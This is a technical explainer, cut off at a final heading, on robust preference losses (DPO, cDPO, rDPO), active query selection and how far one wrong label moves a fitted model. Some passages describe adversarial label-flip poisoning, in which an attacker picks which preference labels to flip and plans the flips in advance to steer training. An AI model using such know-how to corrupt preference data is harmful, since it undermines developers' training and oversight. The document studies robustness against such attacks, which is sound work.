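# Noise-robust preference losses and the influence of single labels under active query selection

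## What are robust preference losses and active query selection?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that fits a model to judgements about which of two outputs is better. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, picks the better of two outputs for a prompt. Training then adjusts the model to score the preferred output higher. Developers of language models use this method, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to teach qualities such as helpfulness that nobody can write as a formula.

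A robust preference loss is a training objective meant to limit the damage done by wrong labels. Active query selection is meant to reduce the cost of labelling. It uses the current model to help choose which pairs to send to the labeller, so that the model can learn as much from fewer labels.

### From a comparison to a loss

Most preference learning rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every output y to a prompt x a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

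P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten points to both changes nothing.

In the standard form of RLHF, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to produce these scores. They choose its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the output that the labeller marked as better and y_l is the other. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce outputs with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage.

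Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model. The language model that best solves the penalised problem has a known form, and rearranging that form gives the reward in terms of the language model itself: r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The awkward term Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the margin

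z = β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

and the loss for one comparison in direct preference optimization (DPO) is −log σ(z).

Suppose β is 0.1, and training so far has raised the log-probability of the preferred output by 12 and lowered that of the other by 8, both relative to the reference model. The margin is 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 2, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(2), about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the labeller had chosen the other output, the margin would be −2, the probability of the recorded label about 0.12 and the loss about 2.13.

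The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, differs just as sharply between the two labels. Rafailov and colleagues show that each comparison's contribution to the gradient is weighted by σ(−z), times β. In the example, σ(−z) is 0.12 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.88 for the label that contradicts it. They consider this weighting useful because most of the correction goes to comparisons the model has in the wrong order, and because a version without it could make the language model degenerate. But the weight is just as high when the model has the order right and the label is wrong.

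### Wrong labels, by accident and by design

A label flip records the worse output as the preferred one. In the loss it reverses the sign of the margin.

Under random noise, each label flips independently of the others at some rate ε. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that replaces human labellers with simulated ones, includes a teacher that makes such mistakes with ε = 0.1, separate from another that draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry labellers also sometimes choose the lower-scored output, but less often as the gap grows: about 12% of the time at a true score difference of 2, and about once in 400 at a difference of 6. Under random noise, the error rate doesn't fall below ε however large the gap is, so with ε = 0.1 the recorded label still contradicts a score difference of 6 about one time in ten.

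Label noise is adversarial when someone sees the data and chooses which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who can pick any K or fewer of the N comparisons and swap the two outputs in each. The attacker may be trying to steer training towards a target model. The defender sees the resulting dataset and knows an upper limit on K, but has no clean labels. When labels arrive one query at a time, the corresponding limit is C flips over the whole run.

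If 50 labels in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons are flipped at random, the errors are spread across the dataset regardless of how much each pair matters. An adversary can choose the 50 flips that do the most harm. A guarantee for random noise can therefore rely on average effects, while a guarantee against an adversary has to hold for the worst possible set of up to 50 flips.

### The remedies in brief

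Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the recorded label from 1 to 1 − ε, and DPO with this change is called conservative DPO (cDPO). Noise correction combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label so that random flips cancel on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the DPO version, here called rDPO, and notes that at ε = 0.5 the labels are pure noise and no learning is possible. Outlier-discounting losses reduce a label's effect on training once the model gives it a very low probability. Trimming drops or down-weights the comparisons that score highest on some measure of loss or impact. Gradient clipping caps the size of an update, though the cap may apply to a whole batch. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) sums the gradients over a batch of prompts and clips the total.

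All five change what a label contributes after it has arrived. Selection has done its work by then.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

In active selection, the developer repeatedly generates many candidate pairs, scores each with a selection rule, sends the highest-scoring pairs to the labeller, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Three kinds of rule are in use, and they can pick very different pairs from the same pool.

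The simplest rule is to query near ties, which are pairs with a predicted probability close to one half and so a margin close to zero. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs. They then had a reward model, standing in for a human labeller, judge only the pair with the smallest margin. The language model had ordered 55% of those pairs correctly, compared with 63% when they picked the pair with the largest margin instead. A near-tie rule therefore finds pairs that the model orders little better than by guessing, so the model can learn from their labels.

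It also finds pairs on which labellers are likely to make mistakes. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), which deals with classification in general, observes that highly uncertain points are desirable to query but typically have noisier labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preference labels are almost certain to be noisy when the near tie is real, because the labeller's choice between two about equally good outputs is close to a coin toss.

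**Poor coverage.** A margin near zero can also mean that the model has not learned to compare these two outputs. One way to tell the cases apart is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Suppose three predictors all give one pair a probability of 0.5, but give another pair 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both pairs average 0.5, so a near-tie rule that uses the average treats them alike. The variance is zero for the first pair and about 0.11 for the second, so a disagreement rule picks the second.

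Strong disagreement tends to be rare. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) reports the variance among five predictors on 37,614 held-out response pairs. The 99th percentile was about fifteen times the median, and only 8.93% of pairs had a variance above 0.02. Average variance was 0.0100 where the ensemble's prediction differed from the synthetic labeller's label and 0.0057 where they matched. A rule that selects pairs by disagreement therefore draws on a small number of unusual pairs, for which the model's own prediction is a less reliable check on the label.

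Optimal design, a branch of statistics, selects similar pairs using geometry. In a linear model, each comparison has a vector v, the difference between the features of its two outputs. The labelled pairs form an information matrix, a weighted sum of the products vvᵀ, which measures how much information the data provide about each direction in parameter space. A D-optimal rule maximises the determinant of this matrix. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this determinant is inversely related to the volume of the confidence region around the estimate. The rule therefore favours pairs whose v points in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. The related G-optimal rule minimises the largest prediction variance over all pairs.

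Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these design rules depend on the width of a pair's confidence interval but not its location. If the whole interval is above zero, the order of the two outputs is already settled, however wide the interval. Zhao and Jun propose querying the pair with the largest interval width minus absolute estimated margin, which combines the coverage idea with the near-tie idea. In one worked case there are d pairs, each informative only about itself, with true margins of 1 except for a single small margin m. A widest-interval rule spreads its queries almost evenly and needs on the order of d/m² labels, while the combined rule needs on the order of d + 1/m² because it concentrates labels on the pair with the small margin. For d = 100 and m = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

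**Large predicted margins.** In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) propose a "preference certainty" rule that picks the pairs with the largest difference between the two predicted rewards. A combined version first keeps the prompts on which the language model's own output is most uncertain, then ranks the pairs by certainty. The rule is motivated by the DPO gradient. A label produces a large update if the model is confident and wrong, and the model is often wrong early in training.

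Almost all of the benefit comes from labels that contradict the model, but these labels can be wrong. Suppose the model orders 98% of the selected pairs correctly and the labeller errs 5% of the time. Then 1.9% of all labels correct the model and 4.9% wrongly contradict it, so over 70% of the contradicting labels, which carry the largest gradient weights, are mistakes. If the model is only 80% accurate, about 19% of labels correct it and 4% wrongly contradict it. The rule is therefore most exposed to noise once the model orders nearly all the selected pairs correctly.

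Researchers have not settled which kind of selection rule works best. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule combining high entropy and large margins had little advantage over random choice.

### An early system with both ingredients

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) combined query selection with an allowance for wrong labels in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, one of the founding papers of the field. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted an ensemble of predictors, usually three, each on its own resampled copy of the labels. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

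They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference between the clips. Half of these random answers are right by chance, so this amounts to an error rate of about 5%. The predicted probability of a label becomes 0.9σ(z) + 0.05. Since this never falls below 0.05, the loss on a single label can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0, whereas the plain logistic loss has no upper limit.

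The experiments don't show how the two parts interact. Christiano and colleagues compared their selection rule with random queries and report that selection made performance worse on some tasks. But those comparisons used synthetic labels that matched the true reward exactly, and none of the listed variants removed the 10% allowance.

### The question

There are two reasons to expect a selected label to carry more weight than a random one. First, selection is meant to shrink the dataset. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind matched the performance of conventional training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000, using simulated feedback and several improvements besides selection. In a plain average over the data, a tenfold cut makes each label count ten times as much. Second, selection rules that favour poorly covered directions choose labels where few others bear on the same parameters,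 so few others can offset a selected label if it is wrong.

Most robust preference losses limit or rescale how much one comparison contributes to the gradient, but how far the fitted parameters move also depends on how strongly the rest of the data constrain them. The question is whether capping each label's contribution cancels the extra weight that active selection gives it, and whether the answer changes when an adversary chooses which labels are wrong rather than errors occurring by chance.

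## How far can one label move the fitted model?

This question has a nearly exact answer for log-linear models, which theorists commonly use to study DPO. In these models, each response y to a prompt x has a fixed list of features ψ(x, y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(θᵀψ(x, y)), where θ is the vector of trained parameters. A linear scoring layer on top of a frozen network has this form.

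The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels when one output's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. If the reference model is log-linear too, with parameters θ_ref, the margin is

z = β(θ − θ_ref)ᵀv,

where v is the pair's feature difference, taken as the output labelled better minus the other.

### The push from a flip

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to θ is β(σ(z) − 1)v. Training moves against the gradient, so a label moves the parameters along v with weight β(1 − σ(z)), which equals the βσ(−z) from the previous section.

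Flipping the label turns the loss from −log σ(z) into −log σ(−z) and the gradient into βσ(z)v. The flip has therefore changed the gradient by

βσ(z)v − β(σ(z) − 1)v = βv.

Flipping a label changes the loss gradient by the same amount whatever the current parameters are, because the σ(z) terms cancel. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved this identity for log-linear DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. It holds because −log σ(−z) exceeds −log σ(z) by exactly z, so a flip adds z to the total loss, and in a log-linear model z has a constant gradient with respect to θ.

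A flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. At the earlier example's margin of 2, removing the correct label accounts for 0.12 of the push and adding the wrong one for 0.88. At a near tie, each accounts for about half, but the total is βv in both cases. Pushes from several flips add up exactly, so an attacker can plan a targeted set of flips before training begins.

In a neural policy, a flip still adds z to the loss, but z is no longer linear in the parameters. Yang and colleagues show that the gradient changes by β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)], which generally varies with θ, so the same flip can push in different directions early and late in training. For a separate reward model, the change is ∇r(x, y_w) − ∇r(x, y_l), which is constant if the reward is linear in its parameters. But how far the final language model moves also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

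### The resistance of the other labels

A label moves the parameters θ until the gradient from the other labels cancels the gradient from that label. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes with θ. Each comparison contributes the matrix β²σ(z)σ(−z)vvᵀ to the curvature. The curvature matrix H is the sum of these matrices over all comparisons, plus the curvature of any penalty on θ.

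At the fitted parameters the gradients sum to zero. After a flip they sum to βv. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the total gradient by about HΔ, so the new fit is roughly where HΔ + βv = 0, which gives

Δ ≈ −βH⁻¹v.

The minus sign means that the fit moves against the preference originally recorded.

This is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if the data changed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning and noted that it covers discrete label changes as well as small adjustments. *DIVINE* (2021), a paper on finding influential training examples, gives the same closed form for a flipped label in logistic regression. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. Resistance is low in directions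 in which the data vary little, because moving the parameters that way barely increases the loss on the other points.

A cruder bound holds without approximation. Suppose the curvature is at least m in every direction, at every value of θ. A lemma in the paper by Yang and colleagues then implies that one flip moves the parameters by at most β‖v‖/m, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If no feature vector is longer than 1, this is at most 2β/m. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² to the summed loss guarantees that m is at least λ. But m can be no larger than the lowest curvature in any direction at any θ, so the bound can be far too pessimistic for a direction that the data cover well.

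### One flip in two directions

Suppose a model has two parameters. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons whose v points in direction A and 10 whose v points in direction B, at right angles to A. All the comparisons are near ties, β is 1, each v has length 1, and there is no penalty.

At a near tie, σ(z)σ(−z) = 1/4, so the curvature is 1,000 × 1/4 = 250 along A and 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 along B. Flipping one label moves the fit by about 1/250 = 0.004 along A, or by about 1/2.5 = 0.4 along B.

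In this example, if the ten B labels split 5–5, the best fit gives each output a probability of 0.5 and the parameter is 0. One flip makes the split 4–6, so the fitted probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6 and the parameter becomes log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. In direction A, one flip changes the split from 500–500 to 499–501, and the parameter moves by 0.004.

Every comparison in this example has a margin of about zero, so a loss that depends only on the margin treats a flipped label in A the same as one in B, even though the flip in B moves the model a hundred times as far.

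### What a loss can cap

The same derivation works for any smooth loss ℓ(z). Flipping a label moves the fit by about −βcH⁻¹v, where c = −ℓ′(z) − ℓ′(−z) and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. The factor c is the label part of the influence. It equals 1 for the logistic loss, and a robust loss can make it smaller. The rest is the pair's leverage, which depends on its position relative to the other data.

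Statisticians put leverage on a scale from 0 to 1. In logistic regression, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, note, the score multiplies a point's own curvature by its exposure to weak directions. In the notation used here it is

h = β²σ(z)σ(−z)vᵀH⁻¹v.

Flipping the label changes the signs of z and v but leaves h the same at a given θ. To first order, h is also the amount by which a flip changes the model's predicted probability for that pair. In the example, h is 0.001 for each A label and 0.1 for each B label, and the B value matches the fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

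Koh and Liang tested the effect of leaving out either part. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and estimated how much each training image affected the loss on one test image. Without the term for the training loss, many images that had almost no effect appeared highly influential. Without H⁻¹, every training image of the same digit as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

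A loss can offer two levels of protection against a label that looks wrong. *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach* (Momozaki and Nakagawa, 2022) distinguishes a bounded influence, which has a ceiling, from a redescending one, which fades to nothing for extreme outliers. The logistic loss provides only the ceiling, because its weight σ(−z) never exceeds 1 but doesn't fade for implausible labels. Momozaki and Nakagawa proved that maximum likelihood never gives a redescending influence in ordinal response models, which predict ordered categories, whichever link function connects the scores to the probabilities. They had to replace the likelihood with a different objective to make the influence fade.

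Even a strict cap can fail to reduce influence, because the loss also supplies the curvature in H. Suppose a developer halves the loss on every comparison. Flipping a label then changes the gradient by half as much, but the curvature from the other labels is also halved, so the fit moves exactly as far as before. A penalty on θ reduces this movement somewhat, because the penalty's curvature stays the same. Otherwise, a robust loss reduces a wrong label's influence only if it shrinks that label's gradient by a larger factor than it shrinks the curvature from the other labels.

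### What selection changes

Active selection can alter the number of labels, the directions they cover and their margins. These have different effects on influence.

Without a penalty, the average leverage score rises as the number of labels falls. The scores add up to the number of parameters, d, so the average over N labels is d/N, however the developer chooses the pairs. In the example, the scores add up to 1,000 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. With 100 parameters, cutting a dataset from 20,000 labels to 2,000 raises the average from 0.005 to 0.05.

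**Coverage.** A rule that seeks poorly covered directions selects queries where a wrong label can move the fit the most at that moment. But each new label also makes the fit harder to move in its direction. With a penalty of λ = 1 and a reference value of 0, flipping a label moves the fit by 0.80 if it is the only label in its direction, and by 0.29 if it is one of ten evenly split labels.

By the end of a run, such a rule can make the largest influence of any single label lower than random selection would with the same number of labels. Suppose the developer in the two-direction example can collect only 20 labels from the pool of 1,010 pairs. A coverage rule would take ten from each direction, and flipping one label would move the parameter for its direction by about 0.4. A random draw of 20 would miss direction B entirely about 82% of the time, and the data would then contain no information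 about that parameter.

Under the coverage rule, each A label is a hundred times more influential than it would be if the whole pool were labelled. The rule saves labels by leaving out 990 in direction A, which would have limited the effect of any single label there. It doesn't make the B labels any more influential.

Near ties are more likely to be mislabelled, but they also add the most curvature, which limits how far a single label can move the fit. The product σ(z)σ(−z) peaks at 1/4 when the margin z is 0 and falls to about 0.018 when z is 4, so a near tie adds about fourteen times as much curvature as a pair with the same v and a margin of 4. If the 1,000 labels in direction A split 982–18 instead of 500–500, the fitted margin is about 4, and flipping one of the majority labels moves the parameter by 0.055 instead of 0.004.

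A near tie therefore has high influence only when few other labels cover its direction. Some near ties have no influence, because the two outputs have the same features and v is zero. In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues found that 35,256 of 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset had zero flip impact under their choice of features. The margin of such a pair stays at zero throughout training, so a rule that queries the smallest margins would query it first, even though neither possible label could change the model.

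By contrast, most of the labels collected by rules that favour large margins agree with the model and add little curvature, so they do little to limit how far a wrong label can move the fit. The relevant margin is the one after training, however, and a pair that was a near tie when the rule selected it may not be one in the final fit.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula −βH⁻¹v treats the curvature as fixed while the parameters move. This works well for the evenly split labels above but less well for lopsided ones. Suppose ten labels in one direction split 9–1, with no penalty. The fitted parameter is log 9, or 2.20, and the curvature is 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the formula gives a shift of 1.11 for any flip. Flipping one of the nine makes the split 8–2 and moves the parameter by only 0.81. Flipping the other label makes the split 10–0, and the best-fitting parameter becomes infinite.

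This second case is why general guarantees need an extra assumption. Yang and colleagues point out that the curvature of unpenalised DPO can fall towards zero as margins grow, so no single positive m holds for every θ. For their guarantees, they assume that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference parameters, which keeps the curvature above zero. Adding a penalty does the same, but it also pulls the fit towards the reference.

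A label's influence also depends on whether it is compared with a correct label or with no label. Flipping a label leaves H unchanged at the old fit, because σ(z)σ(−z) is the same for both signs of z. Removing a label also removes its curvature from H, so the first-order estimate is too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct it by dividing by 1 − h. For the removal of one of ten evenly split labels in direction B, the uncorrected formula gives a shift of 0.20, the corrected formula gives 0.222, and the exact shift is 0.223.

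The correction matters more when labels are scarce. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on image, text and audio features and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The uncorrected estimate typically understated the true effect, while the corrected one stayed close to it. When they shrank a dataset of film reviews but kept its 512 features, the uncorrected estimate got steadily worse. They also added single mislabelled images to a dataset of trucks and cars, and the uncorrected estimate understated how much each one changed the model's prediction for that image. An audit that uses the uncorrected estimate on a small, actively selected dataset could therefore underrate the most influential labels.

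*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives the size of the error for one idealised case, logistic regression on n examples with d normally distributed features, where n is much larger than d². When one example is removed, the error of the first-order estimate scales as d^(3/2)/n², ignoring logarithms. The removal itself moves the parameters by roughly √d/n, so the relative error is about d/n, the same order as the average leverage. Accounting for the curvature lost with the example reduces the relative error to about √d/n. These results concern removals, but the estimate for a flip already uses the right curvature at the old fit, so its error should be closer to the smaller figure.

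These formulas have no comparable guarantee for neural networks, because the loss can have many local minima and training may stop before reaching any of them. The estimates can still help find bad labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a test on reward models trained on data with deliberately flipped labels, which made up 6.56% of one dataset. Reversing the labels with the most harmful estimated influence and retraining raised accuracy by up to 14% on a validation set that favoured concise answers and by up to 16% on one that favoured less sycophantic answers. Accuracy fell slightly on the validation sets with verbose and more sycophantic answers. This is evidence that influence estimates can rank labels usefully in a neural reward model, but ranking labels is less demanding than predicting how far one flip will move the model.

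These estimates all compare two fits to the same set of pairs, so they leave out an effect of active selection. In a live run, a wrong label also changes the model used to choose the next queries, so a run with the wrong label and a run with the correct one can end up with different pairs as well as different labels.

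## Do label smoothing and robust DPO limit a single label?

Conservative DPO (cDPO) reduces one flipped label's effect on the model, and robust DPO (rDPO) increases it. Near ties, neither changes that effect relative to that of the correct labels, because each loss rescales every label's effect by the same factor. At larger margins, however, cDPO can limit a single label's influence, while rDPO can allow it more.

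### Two losses that differ from DPO by a straight line

Both methods assume that a fraction ε of the labels, less than one half, is wrong. Both combine the DPO loss for the recorded label, ℓ(z) = −log σ(z), with the loss for the opposite label, ℓ(−z):

cDPO: (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z)

rDPO: [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

Eric Mitchell proposed cDPO in 2023. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced rDPO and showed how cDPO arises from a model of random label flips. If labels flip at rate ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z), and the cDPO loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of that probability.

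The names cDPO and rDPO are easy to mix up. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO loss, with its plus sign, under the name rDPO. The sign matters because the two losses change a label's effect in opposite directions. In TRL, a widely used open-source training library, the `label_smoothing` setting has served both methods. According to an older page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, passing a noise probability to this setting gives cDPO, while the current page, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, lists it as the flip probability for rDPO.

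Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the two formulas simplify to ℓ(z) + εz for cDPO and ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO. The slope of the DPO loss is σ(z) − 1, and the added linear terms change only the constant in that slope. All three slopes therefore have the form σ(z) − t, where t is the target that training pushes the predicted probability towards. The target is 1 for DPO, 1 − ε for cDPO and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO.

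The three losses differ only by terms linear in the margin, which have no curvature, so at a given margin all three have the same curvature, σ(z)σ(−z). The effect of flipping a label does change. A flip shifts the gradient by cβv, where the factor c from the previous section becomes [t − σ(z)] + [t − σ(−z)] = 2t − 1.

| Loss | Target t | Factor c | t at ε = 0.1 | c at ε = 0.1 | t at ε = 0.3 | c at ε = 0.3 |
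|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cDPO | 1 − ε | 1 − 2ε | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| rDPO | (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) | 1/(1 − 2ε) | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Robust DPO (rDPO) therefore makes a single wrong label count for more, by a factor of 2.5 if the developer assumes that 30% of labels are wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that, on a flipped label, rDPO's updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction than those of DPO or cDPO. They argue that most labels are correct, so the average update is also more aggressive in the right direction.

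### Near ties, only the scale changes

When every fitted margin is small, σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4. Since t = (1 + c)/2, each comparison's gradient is then about β(z/4 − c/2)v. In a log-linear model, setting the sum of these gradients to zero gives

θ − θ_ref ≈ (2c/β)(Σvvᵀ)⁻¹Σv.

The factor c multiplies the whole solution. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one v in the last sum and does not change Σvvᵀ, so the flip changes the solution by the same proportion under all three losses.

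An example with ten labels in a single direction shows how well this holds away from exact ties. If k of n labels favour one output, the fitted probability for that output is 1/2 + c(k/n − 1/2). With a 7–3 split, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the fitted margin is 0.85 for DPO, 0.66 for cDPO and 1.10 for rDPO. One flip makes the split 6–4 and reduces the margins to 0.41, 0.32 and 0.51, which are drops of 52%, 51% and 54%.

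Labels also still differ in leverage. In the two-direction example, flipping a label in the sparse direction moves the fit a hundred times as far as flipping one in the dense direction, with any of the three losses.

### Where scale does matter

Scale matters when the labels are weighed against something that the loss doesn't rescale. In DPO that is the reference model, because the trained policy adds what it learns from the labels to the reference model's preferences. With β = 1 and a penalty of λ = 1 pulling towards the reference, flipping the only label in a given direction moves the parameter by 0.80 under DPO. With ε = 0.1, it moves by 0.64 under cDPO and 1.00 under rDPO. With ε = 0.3, it moves by 0.32 under cDPO and 2.03 under rDPO. If the reference model is sound, cDPO's smaller movement protects against a wrong label, but the model also learns less from a correct one.

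A stronger penalty targets the problem better because it mainly reduces the influence of labels in sparse directions. In the two earlier directions, with curvature 250 and 2.5, one flip moves the DPO fit by 0.004 and 0.4. cDPO with ε = 0.1 cuts both shifts by a fifth, to 0.0032 and 0.32. The plain DPO loss with a penalty of λ = 10 gives about 0.0038 and 0.08, so the shift barely changes in the well-covered direction but falls by four fifths in the sparse one. However, the penalty holds back correct labels in the sparse direction just as strongly.

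Early stopping also makes the scale matter, because when a model stops before reaching its best fit, the distance it has moved depends on the size of its steps. At a margin of zero, a label's push is c/2. With ε = 0.1 that is 0.5 for DPO, 0.4 for cDPO and 0.625 for rDPO, so under plain gradient descent the first step differs by the same proportions. Many developers use AdamW, which removes much of this difference. Hugging Face lists it as a default, along with three passes over the data and no weight decay. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a factor common to all the gradients largely cancels, and the start of training should look much the same under all three losses.

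They differ once the model begins to fit the labels well. The cDPO slope reaches zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, at a margin of log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 0.85 for ε = 0.3. Above this value, the gradient pushes the margin back down. This cap on the margin is also useful because the curvature from a fitted pair can't fade away as it does under DPO. In the previous section, ten labels split 9–1 gave a DPO parameter of 2.20, and flipping the one dissenting label sent it to infinity. Under cDPO with ε = 0.1, the same flip moves the parameter from 1.52 to the cap of 2.20.

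Label smoothing limits a single label's influence by more than a change of scale only when the labels in a direction agree almost unanimously. The drawback is that the model can't express a preference that really is near certain. With a true margin of 6, for example, the better output wins about 399 times in 400, but cDPO with ε = 0.1 caps the model's probability at 9 in 10.

rDPO has no such stopping point. Its target is above 1, which no predicted probability can reach, so its slope approaches −ε/(1 − 2ε) as the margin grows instead of fading to zero. For ε = 0.1 the limit is −0.125, and for ε = 0.3 it is −0.75. At a margin of 6, a label that the model has already fitted gets a weight of 0.0025 under DPO and 0.127 under rDPO with ε = 0.1, about fifty times as much.

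The correction works through that remaining push. Suppose ten similar comparisons have large margins and one of the ten labels is wrong. The nine correct labels each push with a weight of about 0.125, for a total of about 1.125, and the wrong label pushes back with about the same weight, so it no longer lowers the margin. This cancellation requires all ten labels to affect the same parameters. But a coverage rule selects queries that have few similar neighbours, and a flexible neural network can fit even similar pairs separately. In either case, there may be nothing to offset a wrong label, and rDPO will keep pushing the model towards it long after the model has learned it.

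Small samples cause a related problem. With ε = 0.1, the expected number of mistakes in ten labels is one, so rDPO treats a 9–1 split as unanimous agreement and the fitted parameter is infinite. Flipping one of the nine majority labels lowers it to 1.95. Under DPO, the same flip lowers the parameter from 2.20 to 1.39.

### What rDPO guarantees under random flips

The guarantee that Chowdhury and colleagues prove concerns the average over flips. Let z be the margin for the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records that label, and with probability ε it records the opposite one. Averaging the rDPO loss over the two cases gives

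{[(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(z) + [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]ℓ(−z)} / (1 − 2ε).

The first bracket equals 1 − 2ε and the second is zero, which leaves ℓ(z), the DPO loss on the clean label. The rDPO loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss the developer would have computed without noise.

Neither DPO nor cDPO has this property. Suppose labellers would prefer an output 90% of the time without noise, and 10% of the labels are then flipped at random. The recorded labels favour the output 82% of the time. With enough data, DPO fits that 82%, cDPO fits about 76% because it smooths the labels further, and rDPO recovers the original 90%. If 30% of the labels are flipped (ε = 0.3), DPO fits 66%, cDPO 56% and rDPO 90%. cDPO therefore increases the error that random noise causes in estimates of preference strength.

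Chowdhury and colleagues turn this into a bound on the error of the fitted parameters. For a log-linear policy with d parameters and n comparisons, and with enough coverage to do without a penalty, the error is at most of order

[1/(γβ(1 − 2ε))] √(d/n),

where γ is a lower limit on the curvature factor σ(z)σ(−z). Noise therefore multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and matching the accuracy of clean data takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1, 6 times at ε = 0.3 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. A developer who uses active selection to shrink the dataset is moving n the other way.

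The bound also uses an error measure that gives little weight to directions with little data. Converting the bound to Euclidean distance multiplies it by 1/√λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance, so one poorly covered direction can make it very loose. The proof assumes that the learner knows ε and that the pairs come from the starting model's outputs. The theorem doesn't cover active selection, where the pairs depend on earlier labels, some of them wrong.

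The experiments in the 2024 ICML paper used models that were small even then. In one, GPT-2 Large learned to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 comparisons and flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps, DPO had a mean reward of 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on noisy ones. On the noisy labels, smoothing (cDPO) lowered the reward to 0.83, while rDPO reached 0.99. When they instead trained a separate reward model and then applied reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the corrected loss reached 0.94.

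rDPO did well at a very high noise rate, but the conditions suited it. The flips were independent, the rate was known, and the researchers had removed every pair whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less. A common type of selection rule would send those near ties to the labeller first.

A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, whose true noise rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used it for cDPO too. They measured how much training raised the rate at which a judge model preferred the policy's answers to the dataset's chosen ones. For GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 22.2% with DPO, 18.3% with cDPO and 24.3% with rDPO. For Llama-2-7B, it was 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. rDPO improved the most and cDPO the least on both models, but ε was tuned only for rDPO.

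### One error rate for every query

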